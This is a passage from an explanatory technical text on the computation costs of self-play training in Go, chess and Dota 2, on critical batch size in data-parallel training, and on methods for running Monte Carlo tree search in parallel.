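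A few smaller corrections would raise or lower this estimate. Simulations that reach the end of a game need no forward pass. AlphaGo Zero also keeps the relevant part of its search tree from one move to the next, which saves passes if the 1,600 simulations include the ones it kept. The evaluator plays 400 games for each of 700 checkpoints, which adds up to 6% more computation. Even with these corrections, learning used well under 1% of the computation.

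A simpler formula shows where the ratio comes from. If each move takes *S* simulations and the learner uses each position *k* times on average, then

play computation / learning computation ≈ *S*/(3*k*).

Producing a position's search target takes *S* forward passes, and learning from it once takes the equivalent of three. AlphaGo Zero's learner used each position about 1.5 times, so the ratio of self-play to learning computation is again 1,600/(3 × 1.46), or 365. AlphaZero used half as many simulations but learned from each position only about 0.7 times, so its ratio was similar. If batches were drawn at random, about half of the positions AlphaZero generated in Go would never have appeared in one. A self-play program without search, such as QZero, makes only one forward pass per move, so learning takes more computation than play if the learner uses each position even once.

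Chip counts are a poor substitute for this calculation. ELF OpenGo used the same type of GPU for self-play and training, with 250 times as many for self-play, but self-play took nearly 700 times the computation. Each of the learner's GPUs therefore did only about a third as much work as an actor's, perhaps because the learner spent some of its time waiting for games or for other GPUs. AlphaZero used different kinds of chip for the two jobs, so their counts aren't comparable. Its actors ran on first-generation TPUs, which Google designed to run trained networks, not to train them. These were sufficient for self-play because an actor only needs forward passes.

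AlphaGo Zero's developers didn't publish how many self-play workers it used. Tian and colleagues suspect that the workers were its most expensive component, and the play-to-learning ratio supports this. Since each move took 0.4 seconds, finishing 4.9 million games in three days required about 1,500 searches running at once, again assuming 200 moves per game.

### What AlphaZero's Go training cost

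Published totals for AlphaZero's Go training differ, partly because its developers reported two runs. The December 2017 preprint describes the 34-hour run in the table, which comes to 170,000 TPU-hours (19 TPU-years) on 5,000 TPUs, excluding the learner. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, and DeepMind's announcement (2018) both gave the length of the Go run as 13 days. That is 1.56 million TPU-hours (178 TPU-years), and it is the source of the "roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours" that Tsai and colleagues report.

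Wu gives a third figure, 41 TPU-years, and cites the 2018 paper for it. On 5,000 TPUs, that would take three days, which matches neither run. AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days, so the figure may combine AlphaZero's hardware with AlphaGo Zero's duration, but this is a guess. Anyone comparing later programs with AlphaZero should check which total a source uses, because the largest is nine times the smallest.

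The number of chips used for learning also changed, from 64 second-generation TPUs in the preprint to 16 in the 2018 paper. In both, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the self-play games. In the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues say that a first-generation TPU runs forward passes at roughly the same speed as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time, so the self-play hardware was roughly equivalent to 5,000 of those cards.

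Both Go runs made 700,000 updates, so they can be roughly compared. The 34-hour run overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 165,000 updates, which took 8 hours and 40,000 TPU-hours of self-play. The 13-day run needed only 74,000 updates to do the same, but took 30 hours and 150,000 TPU-hours of self-play. Spending longer on self-play per update apparently made each update more useful, but not by enough to reduce the total computation. At the end of training, the first run's program won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and the second run's won 61% under slower time limits. Those scores show little clear benefit from the additional 1.4 million TPU-hours, although a single opponent is a weak test.

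### Waiting for games or using old ones

In the simplest arrangement, which is synchronous, all the actors play a fixed number of games with one version of the network, then stop while the learner updates it. The run is easy to understand and repeat because every game in a round comes from the same known version. This arrangement is also efficient on a single computer, where the same chips can run the games and then the training.

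If play and learning take turns on separate machines, one group of machines is always idle. AlphaGo Zero ran play, learning and evaluation asynchronously, so none of them waited for the others to finish a round. If play and learning had each kept their machines busy throughout the three-day run, taking turns would have extended it to six days. The actors playing the games would also have had to wait for the longest games in each round. AlphaGo Zero allowed games of up to 722 moves, so an actor that had finished a 200-move game could have waited more than twice as long as its own game took for another actor to finish.

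Asynchronous play creates staleness, the gap between the network that produced a game and the network now learning from it. The average gap for AlphaGo Zero can be calculated from the published figures. A game of 200 moves took 80 seconds, during which the learner made about 200 updates. The learner produced a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, and if one failed evaluation, self-play continued with the older network for at least another 1,000. The buffer of recent games added the most staleness, because it took over seven hours to turn over at the run's average speed. A position drawn at random from it had been there for nearly four hours on average, or about 36,000 updates.

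Stale data hurts training in two ways. An old position's search target was produced with a weaker network. If the current policy is already better than that target, training on that target makes the policy worse. The game's result is also out of date, because it shows how the position turned out between two weaker players. Neither problem matters much when the network is changing slowly, but early in training the program can go from beginner to strong player in a few hours.

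A smaller buffer would contain fresher games, but the learner would draw the same positions more often and might memorise them. In KataGo, Wu started the buffer at 250,000 positions, when the network was improving quickly, and expanded it to about 22 million by the end of the run. In a separate test with 600 simulations for every move, the actors produced fewer games, and the network overfitted badly until Wu doubled the buffer.

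Interleaving games also adds to staleness. A chess game that takes 256 seconds instead of 3 spans about 5,500 of AlphaZero's updates instead of 70. An actor can switch to new weights in the middle of a game so that its later moves are up to date, but two versions of the network have then contributed to the result. Over a run of 700,000 updates, a delay of 5,500 is probably acceptable in exchange for full batches. It would matter more in a short run or with very long games.

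One practical lesson from Tian and colleagues' project is that batch normalisation statistics can also become stale. Their networks use batch normalisation to rescale the numbers between layers using their average and spread. During training, these statistics come from the current batch, but during play the network usually relies on running averages collected over many earlier updates. The weights have changed since those updates, so an actor can receive new weights with statistics that fit older ones. A developer can avoid this by recalculating the statistics with the final weights before publishing both.

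It is hard to tell from published results how much staleness weakens play in a large run. Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained over several years, seems to have gained more strength than ELF OpenGo from the same amount of self-play computation. Wu mentions the slower pace as one possible reason, since it reduces delays and the overhead of running so much in parallel. However, Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep as ELF OpenGo's, and Wu compared the programs at equal numbers of simulations, which favours the larger network.

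### Training on volunteers' computers

Leela Zero also shows how loosely actors and learner can be connected, because its actors ran on volunteers' computers. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), contributors donated GPU time to reproduce AlphaZero's approach, and the program succeeded in both Go and chess. The chess version became a separate project, Leela Chess Zero. KataGo, which Wu first trained on at most 28 GPUs, later had a public training run open to volunteers.

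Running self-play on volunteers' computers is practical because it requires little data transfer. Suppose a volunteer's GPU evaluates 1,000 Go positions per second. At 320,000 forward passes per game, it finishes a game in a little over five minutes and uploads 145 kilobytes or less. Downloading a 90-megabyte network over a 50-megabit connection takes about 15 seconds. Even with a new network every hour, the GPU would lose less than half a percent of its time to downloads. If the volunteer turns the computer off overnight, the project gets fewer games, but training can continue on the games it already has.

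Volunteers create problems that a company's data centre doesn't have. Some will run outdated software or old networks, and a few may upload false games. The server can replay the moves with little computation to confirm that they are legal and lead to the stated result. Checking a search target takes much more computation because the server has to repeat the search, so it can check only a sample.

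The project's own mistakes can also slow learning. Wu reports that bugs did so during the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's run. Later, the project added games played with ELF OpenGo's networks to its training data. It could do this because the two programs' networks were compatible and a learner can use game records from any source if they have the right format. Because of these added games, Leela Zero's progress doesn't show what its volunteers' computers could have achieved alone.

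Facebook's concentrated hardware gave it a clear advantage in 2018. An early ELF OpenGo network beat Leela Zero's April 2018 network by 980 games to 18, with each side given 50 seconds per move. Leela Zero's volunteers continued their work, and in Wu's later tests the project's last several networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo's final one.

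## How this differs from data-parallel training

Data-parallel training, the usual way to train one neural network on many machines, requires the machines to exchange data at every update. A volunteer's computer on a home internet connection would therefore be nearly useless for it, though the same computer can generate self-play games. Data-parallel workers also reach diminishing returns for a different reason than self-play actors do.

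### One update on many machines

In data-parallel training, every machine holds a complete copy of the network. One update takes five steps:

1. The system draws a batch of *B* examples and divides it equally among *N* machines.
2. Each machine runs forward passes on its *B*/*N* examples and measures the loss.
3. Each machine runs a backward pass to calculate its local gradient *G*_i, which gives a direction and size of change for every weight.
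4. The machines exchange their local gradients and compute the average, *G* = (1/*N*) Σ_i *G*_i.
5. Every machine applies the same change to its weights, so the copies stay identical, and the next update begins.

In data-parallel training, the average of the machines' gradients equals the gradient that one machine would have calculated from the whole batch, except when the model has layers such as batch normalisation, whose statistics depend on how the batch is split. Splitting the batch therefore changes little except how long an update takes.

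The exchange in step 4 moves a lot of data because a gradient has one number for every weight, which comes to about 90 megabytes for AlphaGo Zero's smaller network. Its learner made an update every 0.37 seconds, so each of its GPUs had to exchange at least 240 megabytes per second. An actor needed new weights at most once per 1,000 updates, so it received at most a thousandth of that traffic. Over a 50-megabit-per-second home connection, receiving the average gradient alone would have taken over 14 seconds per update, and the three-day run would have lasted nearly four months.

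### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

With more machines, each one can process fewer examples, but exchanging gradients soon takes longer than computing them. The alternative is to keep the number of examples per machine fixed and enlarge the batch. How much this helps depends on how much the gradients differ between examples.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measure the disagreement with the gradient noise scale. Let *G* now be the true gradient, averaged over all possible examples, and let tr(Σ) be the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all the weights. The simple form of the noise scale is

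*B*_simple = tr(Σ) / |*G*|².

Averaging the gradients of *B* independent examples divides the variance by *B*. The expected squared error of a batch's gradient, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is therefore *B*_simple/*B*, where *B*_simple is the noise scale. The gradient is mostly noise when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale. Once the batch is much larger, any two random batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch mostly repeats work.

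A data-parallel system can measure the noise scale with little extra computation because it already has gradients from two batch sizes, one machine's share and the whole batch. The expected squared length of a gradient from *B* examples is |*G*|² + tr(Σ)/*B*. Suppose eight machines process 256 examples each, and the squared length averages 5 for the local gradients and 1.5 for the combined one. Solving the two equations gives |*G*|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 1,024, so the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|*G*|², is 1,024 examples.

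Noise slows training because it forces the learner to take smaller steps. If the learner moves the weights a distance ε along a batch's gradient, the expected loss changes by approximately

−ε|*G*|² + ½ε² (*G*ᵀ*HG* + tr(*H*Σ)/*B*),

where *H* is the matrix of the loss's curvature. The first term is the progress, and the second is the penalty for overshooting, which noise increases. With the best choice of ε, the improvement from one update is

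Δ*L* = Δ*L*_max / (1 + *B*_noise/*B*), with *B*_noise = tr(*H*Σ) / (*G*ᵀ*HG*).

A batch of size *B*_noise gives half the progress of an infinitely large one. If the curvature is the same in every direction, *B*_noise equals *B*_simple.

Over a whole training run, the same trade-off leads to the critical batch size, *B*_crit. McCandlish and colleagues' equations imply that the work needed to reach a given level of performance is

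updates = *S*_min (1 + *B*_crit/*B*)

examples = *S*_min (*B* + *B*_crit).

*S*_min is the number of updates a run would need with an unlimited batch size. In the table, *S*_min is 10,000, *B*_crit is 1,000, and each machine is assumed to process 125 examples per update.

| Batch size | Machines | Updates | Examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | 90,000 | 11.25 million | 1 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 20,000 | 20 million | 4.5 |
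| 8,000 | 64 | 11,250 | 90 million | 8 |
| 64,000 | 512 | 10,156 | 650 million | 8.9 |

At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. If 8 machines together process a batch of that size, going to 64 saves 44% of the time but uses 4.5 times as many examples. No number of machines could make the run more than 9 times as fast as it is on one. These figures ignore the time spent exchanging gradients.

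McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image recognition, language modelling and games. The simple noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude, over a range from 20 examples for a small image autoencoder to more than 10 million for the video game Dota 2. They lacked the resources to measure the critical size for Dota, so they used the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team trained with as a lower bound. The noise scale usually grew during training, because the true gradient shrinks faster than the variation between examples' gradients as the network improves.

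### Measurements from language models

Language models are the largest use of data-parallel training. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and counted the updates needed to reach a target loss. They found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. With the data held fixed, a model ten times larger had a critical batch size only about 22% higher.

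*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives Zhang and colleagues' law relating batch size to data as *B** = 22.91 *D*^0.47, where *D* is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). With 100 times as much data, a developer can use a batch about 9 times as large and train efficiently on about 9 times as many machines. The run still needs more than 11 times as many sequential updates.

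These sizes depend on how researchers define "critical". Zhang and colleagues chose the batch at which a run needs 20% more updates than perfect scaling predicts. In McCandlish and colleagues' formula, a batch that uses 20% more than the minimum number of examples is a fifth of *B*_crit. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) used a third criterion, a significant rise in the best achievable loss. With 10.4 billion training tokens, batches of up to 2 million tokens caused no such rise, although Zhang and colleagues' law puts the critical size at about 1.2 million.

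The critical batch size also changes during a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly on the open language models OLMo 1B and 7B. They resumed training from saved copies of each model at different points in the run, trained each copy with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. That batch size was close to zero at the start, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained a 1B model to a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates.

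Developers of large models already increase the batch size this way. *LIBRA* (2026) lists Llama 3, which went from 4 million to 16 million tokens per batch, and MiniMax-01, which went from 16 million to 128 million.

In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, the noise scale was a poor estimate. It was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the 7B model it did not even follow the same trend. The theory assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, but developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser, which scales the step separately for each weight.

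In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a milder discrepancy across 433 training runs. The noise scale was too low for language and image generation and too high for image classification, but followed the general trend. They suggest that Merrill and colleagues measured something closer to the largest batch that does not break training, which would explain part of the difference. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate, and this evidence seems to support that view.

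The formula also fails for small batches. It implies that a batch of one example always makes the best use of data, but Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that this conflicts with results from AdamW, a common version of Adam. He fits the final loss of language models with

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *C*/*M*^β + *F*/*K*^γ,

where *N* is the number of weights, *M* the batch size in tokens and *K* the number of updates. The other letters are constants, renamed here to avoid clashes. For a fixed amount of data, the best batch in his main dataset grows roughly as *D*^0.57, and is about 300,000 tokens for 10 billion tokens of data. His formula also makes the limit of data-parallel training easy to see. A larger batch reduces only the term containing *M*, and no batch is large enough to remove the penalty for making too few updates.

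### What actors and search add

Adding gradient workers brings each update closer to the exact gradient of the current loss, but that loss depends on the training targets. In the earlier example with three moves, 50 simulations gave the best move a target probability of about 0.70, and 800 simulations gave it 0.91. If the learner has only the 50-simulation targets, averaging over a million examples will train the policy more precisely towards 0.70. Deeper search would give the learner a better target, even with the same batch size.

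Extra actors supply new positions. These give the network more situations to learn from and make it harder to memorise results. They also reduce gradient noise, because the *B* in the formulas counts independent examples, and positions from the same game are not independent. If each game contributes *m* positions to a batch and their gradients have a correlation of ρ, the batch is worth only

*B* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

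independent examples. With an invented correlation of 0.5, a batch of 2,048 positions from 32 games is worth about 63 independent examples. The same number of positions from 2,048 different games would be worth the full 2,048.

Self-play can use far more hardware per update than data-parallel training at the same batch size. The critical batch size limits only how many machines can usefully share the learner's work, which was less than 1% of AlphaGo Zero's computation. Actors playing separate games could share the rest.

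Actors and gradient workers are both copies of one network working on different inputs, and they differ mainly in how long their results remain useful. A gradient worker calculates a local gradient for the current weights and has to deliver it before the next update, while an actor's game record can remain in the replay buffer for thousands of updates.

The learner itself usually uses data-parallel training. AlphaGo Zero's learner split each batch of 2,048 positions across 64 GPUs, 32 per GPU. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) used the same batch size on a single computer with eight GPUs, which also ran the self-play games. In 2.5 days, the system ran about 100 billion simulations and its learner processed 837 million examples. Assuming one forward pass per simulation, play took about 40 times as much computation as learning. This ratio is much lower than AlphaGo Zero's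 because Braun used at most 800 simulations per move and trained on each new position up to four times.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, learned through large-scale self-play without search. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight for control of a map, and neither team can see all of it. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program makes some 20,000 decisions in that time (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although the matches allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

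The program chose each action directly from its network's probabilities. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they led to better results than the network predicted, and limits how far each update can change the policy. Search compares several moves from the same position, but PPO uses only what followed the action taken. Thousands of other decisions also affect the result of a Dota game, so the result is weak evidence of whether any single action was good. McCandlish and colleagues expected this difficulty to increase gradient noise.

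OpenAI Five dealt with the noise by averaging over very large batches. At its peak, 1,536 GPUs each processed 120 samples of 16 consecutive time steps, or about 2.9 million time steps per update. Even counting each 16-step sample as one example, the batch was 90 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but OpenAI Five clearly needed a much larger data-parallel learner.

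OpenAI Five also needed a lot of hardware to play its games. The game ran on ordinary processors, and a separate pool of GPUs ran the network for many games at once. OpenAI's announcement of an early version reports using 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs, which together played 180 years of Dota per day.

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of batch size early in training. They compared a baseline batch of 123,000 time steps with batches of up to 983,000, adding machines for both play and learning so that each larger batch contained new data. With a batch eight times as large, the program needed 40% as many updates to reach a fixed rating, and therefore about 3.2 times as much total computation. That rating was well above that of a scripted player that could beat beginners, but far below the final program's.

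This speed-up implies a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps under McCandlish and colleagues' formula. But McCandlish and colleagues had measured a noise scale of at least 10 million for an early version of the full game, which would imply a speed-up of about 7. One explanation is that the experiment covered only early training, when the noise scale is usually lower, and Berner and colleagues did see larger speed-ups at higher ratings. Another is that Berner and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have limited the gains from larger batches.

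In another experiment, Berner and colleagues kept the learner the same and changed only the number of machines playing games. With fewer machines, the learner got fewer new games and had to reuse the same data more often. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so adding machines helped until each sample was used about once. Berner and colleagues point out that adding these machines can be a cheap way to speed up training, since the game runs on ordinary processors.

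Fresh data mattered just as much. A delay of about eight network versions, or 256 updates, slowed learning significantly, although it was only a few minutes in a run lasting months. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned from positions that were hours old on average. The difference probably comes from the training targets. PPO's calculation depends on how likely the current network is to take the recorded action, so it becomes unreliable as the network changes, while a search target stays useful as long as it is better than the network's own policy. Search therefore provides better targets and also makes it easier to spread self-play over loosely connected machines.

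### How many actors are useful

The learner's speed is the first limit on adding actors. AlphaGo Zero's learner processed about 5,500 positions per second, while its actors produced about 3,800. With twice as many actors playing the same kind of games, the learner would never have trained on some of the new positions. AlphaZero reached this point in Go, where its learner skipped about half the positions.

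Extra self-play can still help after that, because the positions in each batch come from more games or from more recent networks. AlphaZero's longer Go run used more hardware time on self-play per update, and it needed fewer updates than the shorter run to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Other differences between the two runs may have contributed.

A system can also have too few actors. Braun's learner ran updates in blocks of 500, and each block used 1,024,000 examples. Under a limit of four uses per new position, a block needed 256,000 new positions, and the learner waited if the actors had not produced them. More actors would shorten that wait, but once it was gone, adding actors could not make the 500 updates run faster.

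The second limit is the number of generations, or successive versions of the network that generate games. If an unlimited number of actors played with the first, random network, the learner could become very good at predicting that network's searches, but those searches would still be poor. A better search requires a better network. More actors can make each generation's data richer, but they cannot play the tenth generation's games before the ninth generation has finished learning.

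Nobody knows the smallest number of generations that would produce a superhuman Go player. The first AlphaGo Zero run produced about 700 saved networks because its developers chose to save one every 1,000 updates. Braun's figures imply about 800 generations for his chess program, but that number also depends on the size of his training blocks.

Finally, a generation cannot learn from the result of a game before the game ends. A game of 200 moves at 0.4 seconds per move takes 80 seconds. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 700 networks had waited for one full game, the waiting alone would have taken

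700 × 80 seconds = 56,000 seconds, or about 16 hours.

The run took 72 hours. Even with unlimited actors and instant learner updates, this arrangement could have been at most about 4.6 times as fast.

The 16-hour figure is a rough lower bound. The evaluator rejected some of the 700 networks, so fewer than 700 generations played games, which would lower the figure. But if each generation had waited for a game of the maximum length, 722 moves, the total would have been about 56 hours. The learner could avoid this wait by starting with the games that finish first, but those would be mostly short, and the network would train on too few long games.

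Asynchronous training removes the wait between generations by letting the learner continue with older games while new ones are in progress, but the results of the new games arrive no sooner. For OpenAI Five, waiting for even one round of games to finish could have taken up to two hours. Its actors instead sent data after every 256 time steps, about once a minute, and the learner used the network's value estimates in place of the unknown result. TD-Gammon had also learned from later estimates before a game ended. The disadvantage is that errors in those estimates become part of the training data.

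Starting games from later positions also brings results sooner. Braun started about half of his games from archived positions, though mainly to explore alternatives the program had not tried. In a full game of Go, the 1,600 simulations before each of the 200 moves take up most of the 80 seconds. Using fewer simulations would finish the game sooner but worsen the targets. To finish sooner without reducing the search, an actor needs faster hardware or a way to run many simulations of the same search at once.

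## Running a single search in parallel

An actor fills its batches by interleaving hundreds of games, but a match has only one position to search at a time. If each simulation waits for the one before it, the hypothetical chip from the earlier examples evaluates 1,000 positions per second instead of 64,000. To fill its batches, the search has to start new simulations before earlier ones have returned, so it selects moves to explore without those results.

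### Why simulations depend on each other

Suppose two moves each have a prior of 0.5 and 10 simulations. The evaluations of the first move add up to 6.0, for an average *Q* of 0.60, and those of the second add up to 5.5, for an average of 0.55. With an exploration constant of 1.5, their selection scores are 0.905 and 0.855, so the next simulation takes the first move.

The simulation after that depends on the result. If the network gives the new leaf a value of 0.8, the first move's average rises to 0.62 and the search selects that move again. If the value is −0.8, the average falls to 0.47 and the search switches to the second move.

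A parallel search has to start new simulations before it knows the results of those still running. AlphaZero's selection rule involves no randomness, so simulations that start from the same tree all follow the same path to the same leaf. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Watch the Unobserved*, call this the collapse of exploration.

Even if all the simulations reach different leaves, running them in parallel limits the depth of the tree. Each simulation adds a position one move below an existing one, so a line ten moves deep takes at least ten successive evaluations. A search that runs 100 simulations one at a time could follow a single line for 100 moves. If it runs them 16 at a time from an empty tree, it finishes in seven rounds, so no line can be more than seven moves deep.

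### Separate trees and repeated evaluations

Root parallelisation, which requires hardly any communication between machines, is the simplest way to avoid these problems. Each machine builds its own tree from the current position, and at the end the program adds up the simulation counts for each move.

This made some sense when Go programs evaluated leaves with partly random games, because each machine played different games and the machines' errors partly cancelled. But no tree was deeper than one machine could build in the available time. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Go in which the method did poorly with even a few machines.

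A neural network removes most of the remaining benefit of building separate trees, because it always gives the same position the same value. Sixteen machines with the same network and selection rule build identical trees. Adding their visit counts multiplies every count by 16 and leaves each move's share unchanged. Random noise at the root would make the trees differ, but the search would use simulations on moves it explored only because of the noise.

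Oren and colleagues tested root parallelisation with Gumbel MCTS on board games and single-player tasks, and found that adding trees did not effectively improve play. For the board games, they set the scale of the algorithm's random numbers to zero, so the trees could hardly have differed and adding more was almost certain not to help. The continuous control tasks are a better test because each tree sampled its own actions below the root.

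Leaf parallelisation keeps one tree but has every machine evaluate the same leaf. If the evaluation is a random game that ends in +1 or −1, averaging 16 games cuts the standard error to a quarter of that of a single game. If it is a forward pass through a fixed network, all 16 machines return the same number. A Go program can get up to eight slightly different evaluations by rotating and reflecting the board, but they still provide information about only one position.

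### Virtual loss

In tree parallelisation, many simulations share one tree, so the program needs a way to send them to different leaves. The usual method is virtual loss, in which the program records a temporary loss, with a value of −1, for each move a simulation passes through. When the real evaluation arrives, it replaces the temporary loss.

In the example, the first simulation selects the first move. That move's value sum drops from 6.0 to 5.0 and its count rises from 10 to 11, so its average is now 5/11, or about 0.45. Its exploration bonus also falls slightly, because the pending simulation counts as a visit. The second move still averages 0.55, so the next simulation selects it.

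Virtual loss is easy to add to an existing program, and AlphaGo used a stronger form that counted each pending simulation as three lost games. However, virtual loss treats every pending simulation as a loss, even on moves that have done well so far. Liu and colleagues argue that this can steer simulations away from the best move even when earlier results already strongly favor it. They cite earlier work in which virtual loss weakened play with only four workers.

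A virtual loss has much less effect on a move that already has many simulations. If both moves had 1,000 simulations instead of 10, with the same averages, one virtual loss would reduce the first move's average only from 0.600 to 0.598. It would then take about 30 pending simulations on the first move, rather than one, to make the second look better.

Two simulations can still reach the same leaf, particularly when the tree is small. Both increase the simulation counts, although the second evaluation adds no information. If the program trains on those counts, the training target overstates the evidence for the move that leads to that leaf.

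### Counting pending simulations

Liu and colleagues' alternative, called WU-UCT, records that a simulation is under way without guessing its result. For each position, the program keeps a count *O* of pending simulations alongside the count *N* of completed ones. Their selection rule takes the move with the largest

*V*′ + β √(2 ln(*N* + *O*) / (*N*′ + *O*′)),

where *V*′ is the average value of the position after the move, *N*′ and *O*′ are that position's counts, and β controls exploration. The value uses only completed simulations. The pending ones reduce the exploration bonus, as they will once they finish.

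This formula is for an older form of MCTS without a policy network, but the same idea works with AlphaZero's selection rule. The table compares this idea with virtual loss when the search starts four simulations in the two-move example before any results arrive. Each cell gives the scores of the first and second moves.

| Simulation | Virtual loss | Choice | Pending counts only | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
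| 1 | 0.905, 0.855 | First | 0.905, 0.855 | First |
| 2 | 0.741, 0.862 | Second | 0.886, 0.862 | First |
| 3 | 0.748, 0.702 | First | 0.871, 0.870 | First |
| 4 | 0.610, 0.709 | Second | 0.857, 0.877 | Second |

Virtual loss divides the four simulations equally, while the counting rule sends three of them to the better move. A serial search would make the same choices as the counting rule if each new evaluation equaled the move's average so far, so the counting rule goes wrong only to the extent that evaluations differ from that average. However, it must also separate the three simulations further down the tree.

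Liu and colleagues tested WU-UCT on 15 Atari games, with 16 workers and 128 simulations per decision. One master process kept the tree, chose the paths and recorded the results, and the workers did the slow evaluations. WU-UCT had the highest average score of the four parallel methods in 12 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Serial search | 23,021 |
| WU-UCT | 19,804 |
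| Tree parallelisation with virtual loss | 14,000 |
| Root parallelisation | 7,156 |
| Leaf parallelisation | 5,378 |

The serial search took about 16 times as long. It scored higher than WU-UCT in nine of the 15 games and lower in four, so searching in parallel probably still weakened play somewhat. Many of the differences are uncertain because each game was run only ten times. WU-UCT's advantage over virtual loss was statistically significant in seven games. The workers evaluated leaves by playing on with a trained policy, not with a single forward pass, and the tests did not include chess or Go.

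Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, examine when the loss from parallel search disappears. They measure regret, which is the expected shortfall between the best path's value and the value of the path each simulation took, added up over all *n* simulations. For a serial search, regret grows in proportion to ln *n*. For WU-UCT with *M* workers, they prove a bound that adds a term proportional to

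*M* / √(ln *n*).

Doubling the number of workers doubles the total extra regret of the search. Going from 1,000 simulations to a million reduces that total by only 29%, but the total is then spread over 1,000 times as many simulations, so the extra regret per simulation falls by a factor of about 1,400. The proof covers only trees two moves deep, and chess searches go much deeper.

They also prove that a parallel search's extra regret can vanish in every problem only if the search meets two conditions. Its counts must include pending simulations, and its average values must match those a serial search would have once those simulations finished. WU-UCT meets the first condition, but none of the existing methods they examined meets the second, which would require correctly predicting the results of the pending simulations.

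### Sampling paths independently

With both virtual loss and pending counts, each simulation must take into account the marks left by earlier ones, so simulations passing through the same position have to select their moves one at a time. This affects every simulation, because they all pass through the root. The delay matters little if evaluation is slow, but sequential selection suits GPUs poorly, because they work best when performing the same steps for a whole batch at once.

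Particle Monte Carlo tree search, which Oren and colleagues introduced in May 2026, lets the simulations choose at the same time by making the choice random. At each position, the search computes an improved policy of the same form as Gumbel MuZero's training target:

π(*a*) ∝ *P*(*a*) exp(β*Q*(*a*)),

where β grows with the number of simulations. Each of several particles, or simultaneous simulations, samples its own path down the tree. To make them spread out more, the search samples from a flatter distribution, proportional to π(*a*)^(1/1.5), and gives each particle a weight of π divided by its sampling probability to correct for the change.

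Suppose π gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The flatter distribution gives them about 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16. If four particles start and two reach the same leaf through the first move, while the others take the second and third moves, the search merges the two duplicates and adds their weights. The three remaining paths have shares of 0.63, 0.21 and 0.16. It then calculates the effective sample size,

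1 / (0.63² + 0.21² + 0.16²) ≈ 2.2,

and updates the root as if about 2.2 simulations had finished, not four. This prevents duplicates from counting as independent evidence. A further correction, made after the evaluations arrive, reduces the weight of a path whose last move turned out to be terrible, so that one avoidable blunder does not drag down every position above it.

Oren and colleagues compared this method with virtual loss and with virtual mean, which treats a pending simulation as if it had returned the current average. All three methods used the same networks and numbers of simulations. The programs played chess, Go on 19×19 and 9×9 boards, and Gardner chess, which uses a 5×5 board. Games started from balanced openings that each program played from both sides. Across the four games, the particle search became stronger with more particles, and it matched or beat the other two methods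 overall.

In a separate timing test on 9×9 Go, its running time also grew much more slowly with the number of particles. This comparison is less fair than the one of playing strength, because Oren and colleagues wrote all three methods for synchronous batches, which forced the virtual-loss search to choose its paths one after another. They acknowledge that this setup is not the best case for virtual loss, since programs normally run it on separate threads that wait only when they meet at the same position.

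The networks were also small. The chess network had six residual blocks and learned from self-play with 24 simulations per move, so the tests do not show how much a top chess program would gain by switching. The better Go and chess programs already use carefully tuned versions of virtual loss.

### What parallel leaves cost in chess

Braun measured the loss directly in September 2026, using the final network from his chess project. He kept the number of simulations per move at 1,000 and changed only how many leaves the search evaluated at once. The opponent was Stockfish 13, limited to 20,000 positions per move.

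| Simultaneous leaves | Elo | Change | Match time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,823 | – | 18.1–18.5 minutes |
| 4 | 2,804 | −19 | 3.4–3.8 minutes |
| 16 | 2,778 | −45 | 1.3–1.8 minutes |

The match that evaluated 16 leaves at a time took about one-eleventh as long as the serial match. The four-leaf match was about five times as fast as the serial one, but evaluating four leaves together can cut the number of batches by at most a factor of four. Something else must have contributed, such as shorter games or a less busy computer, so the timings are only a rough guide.

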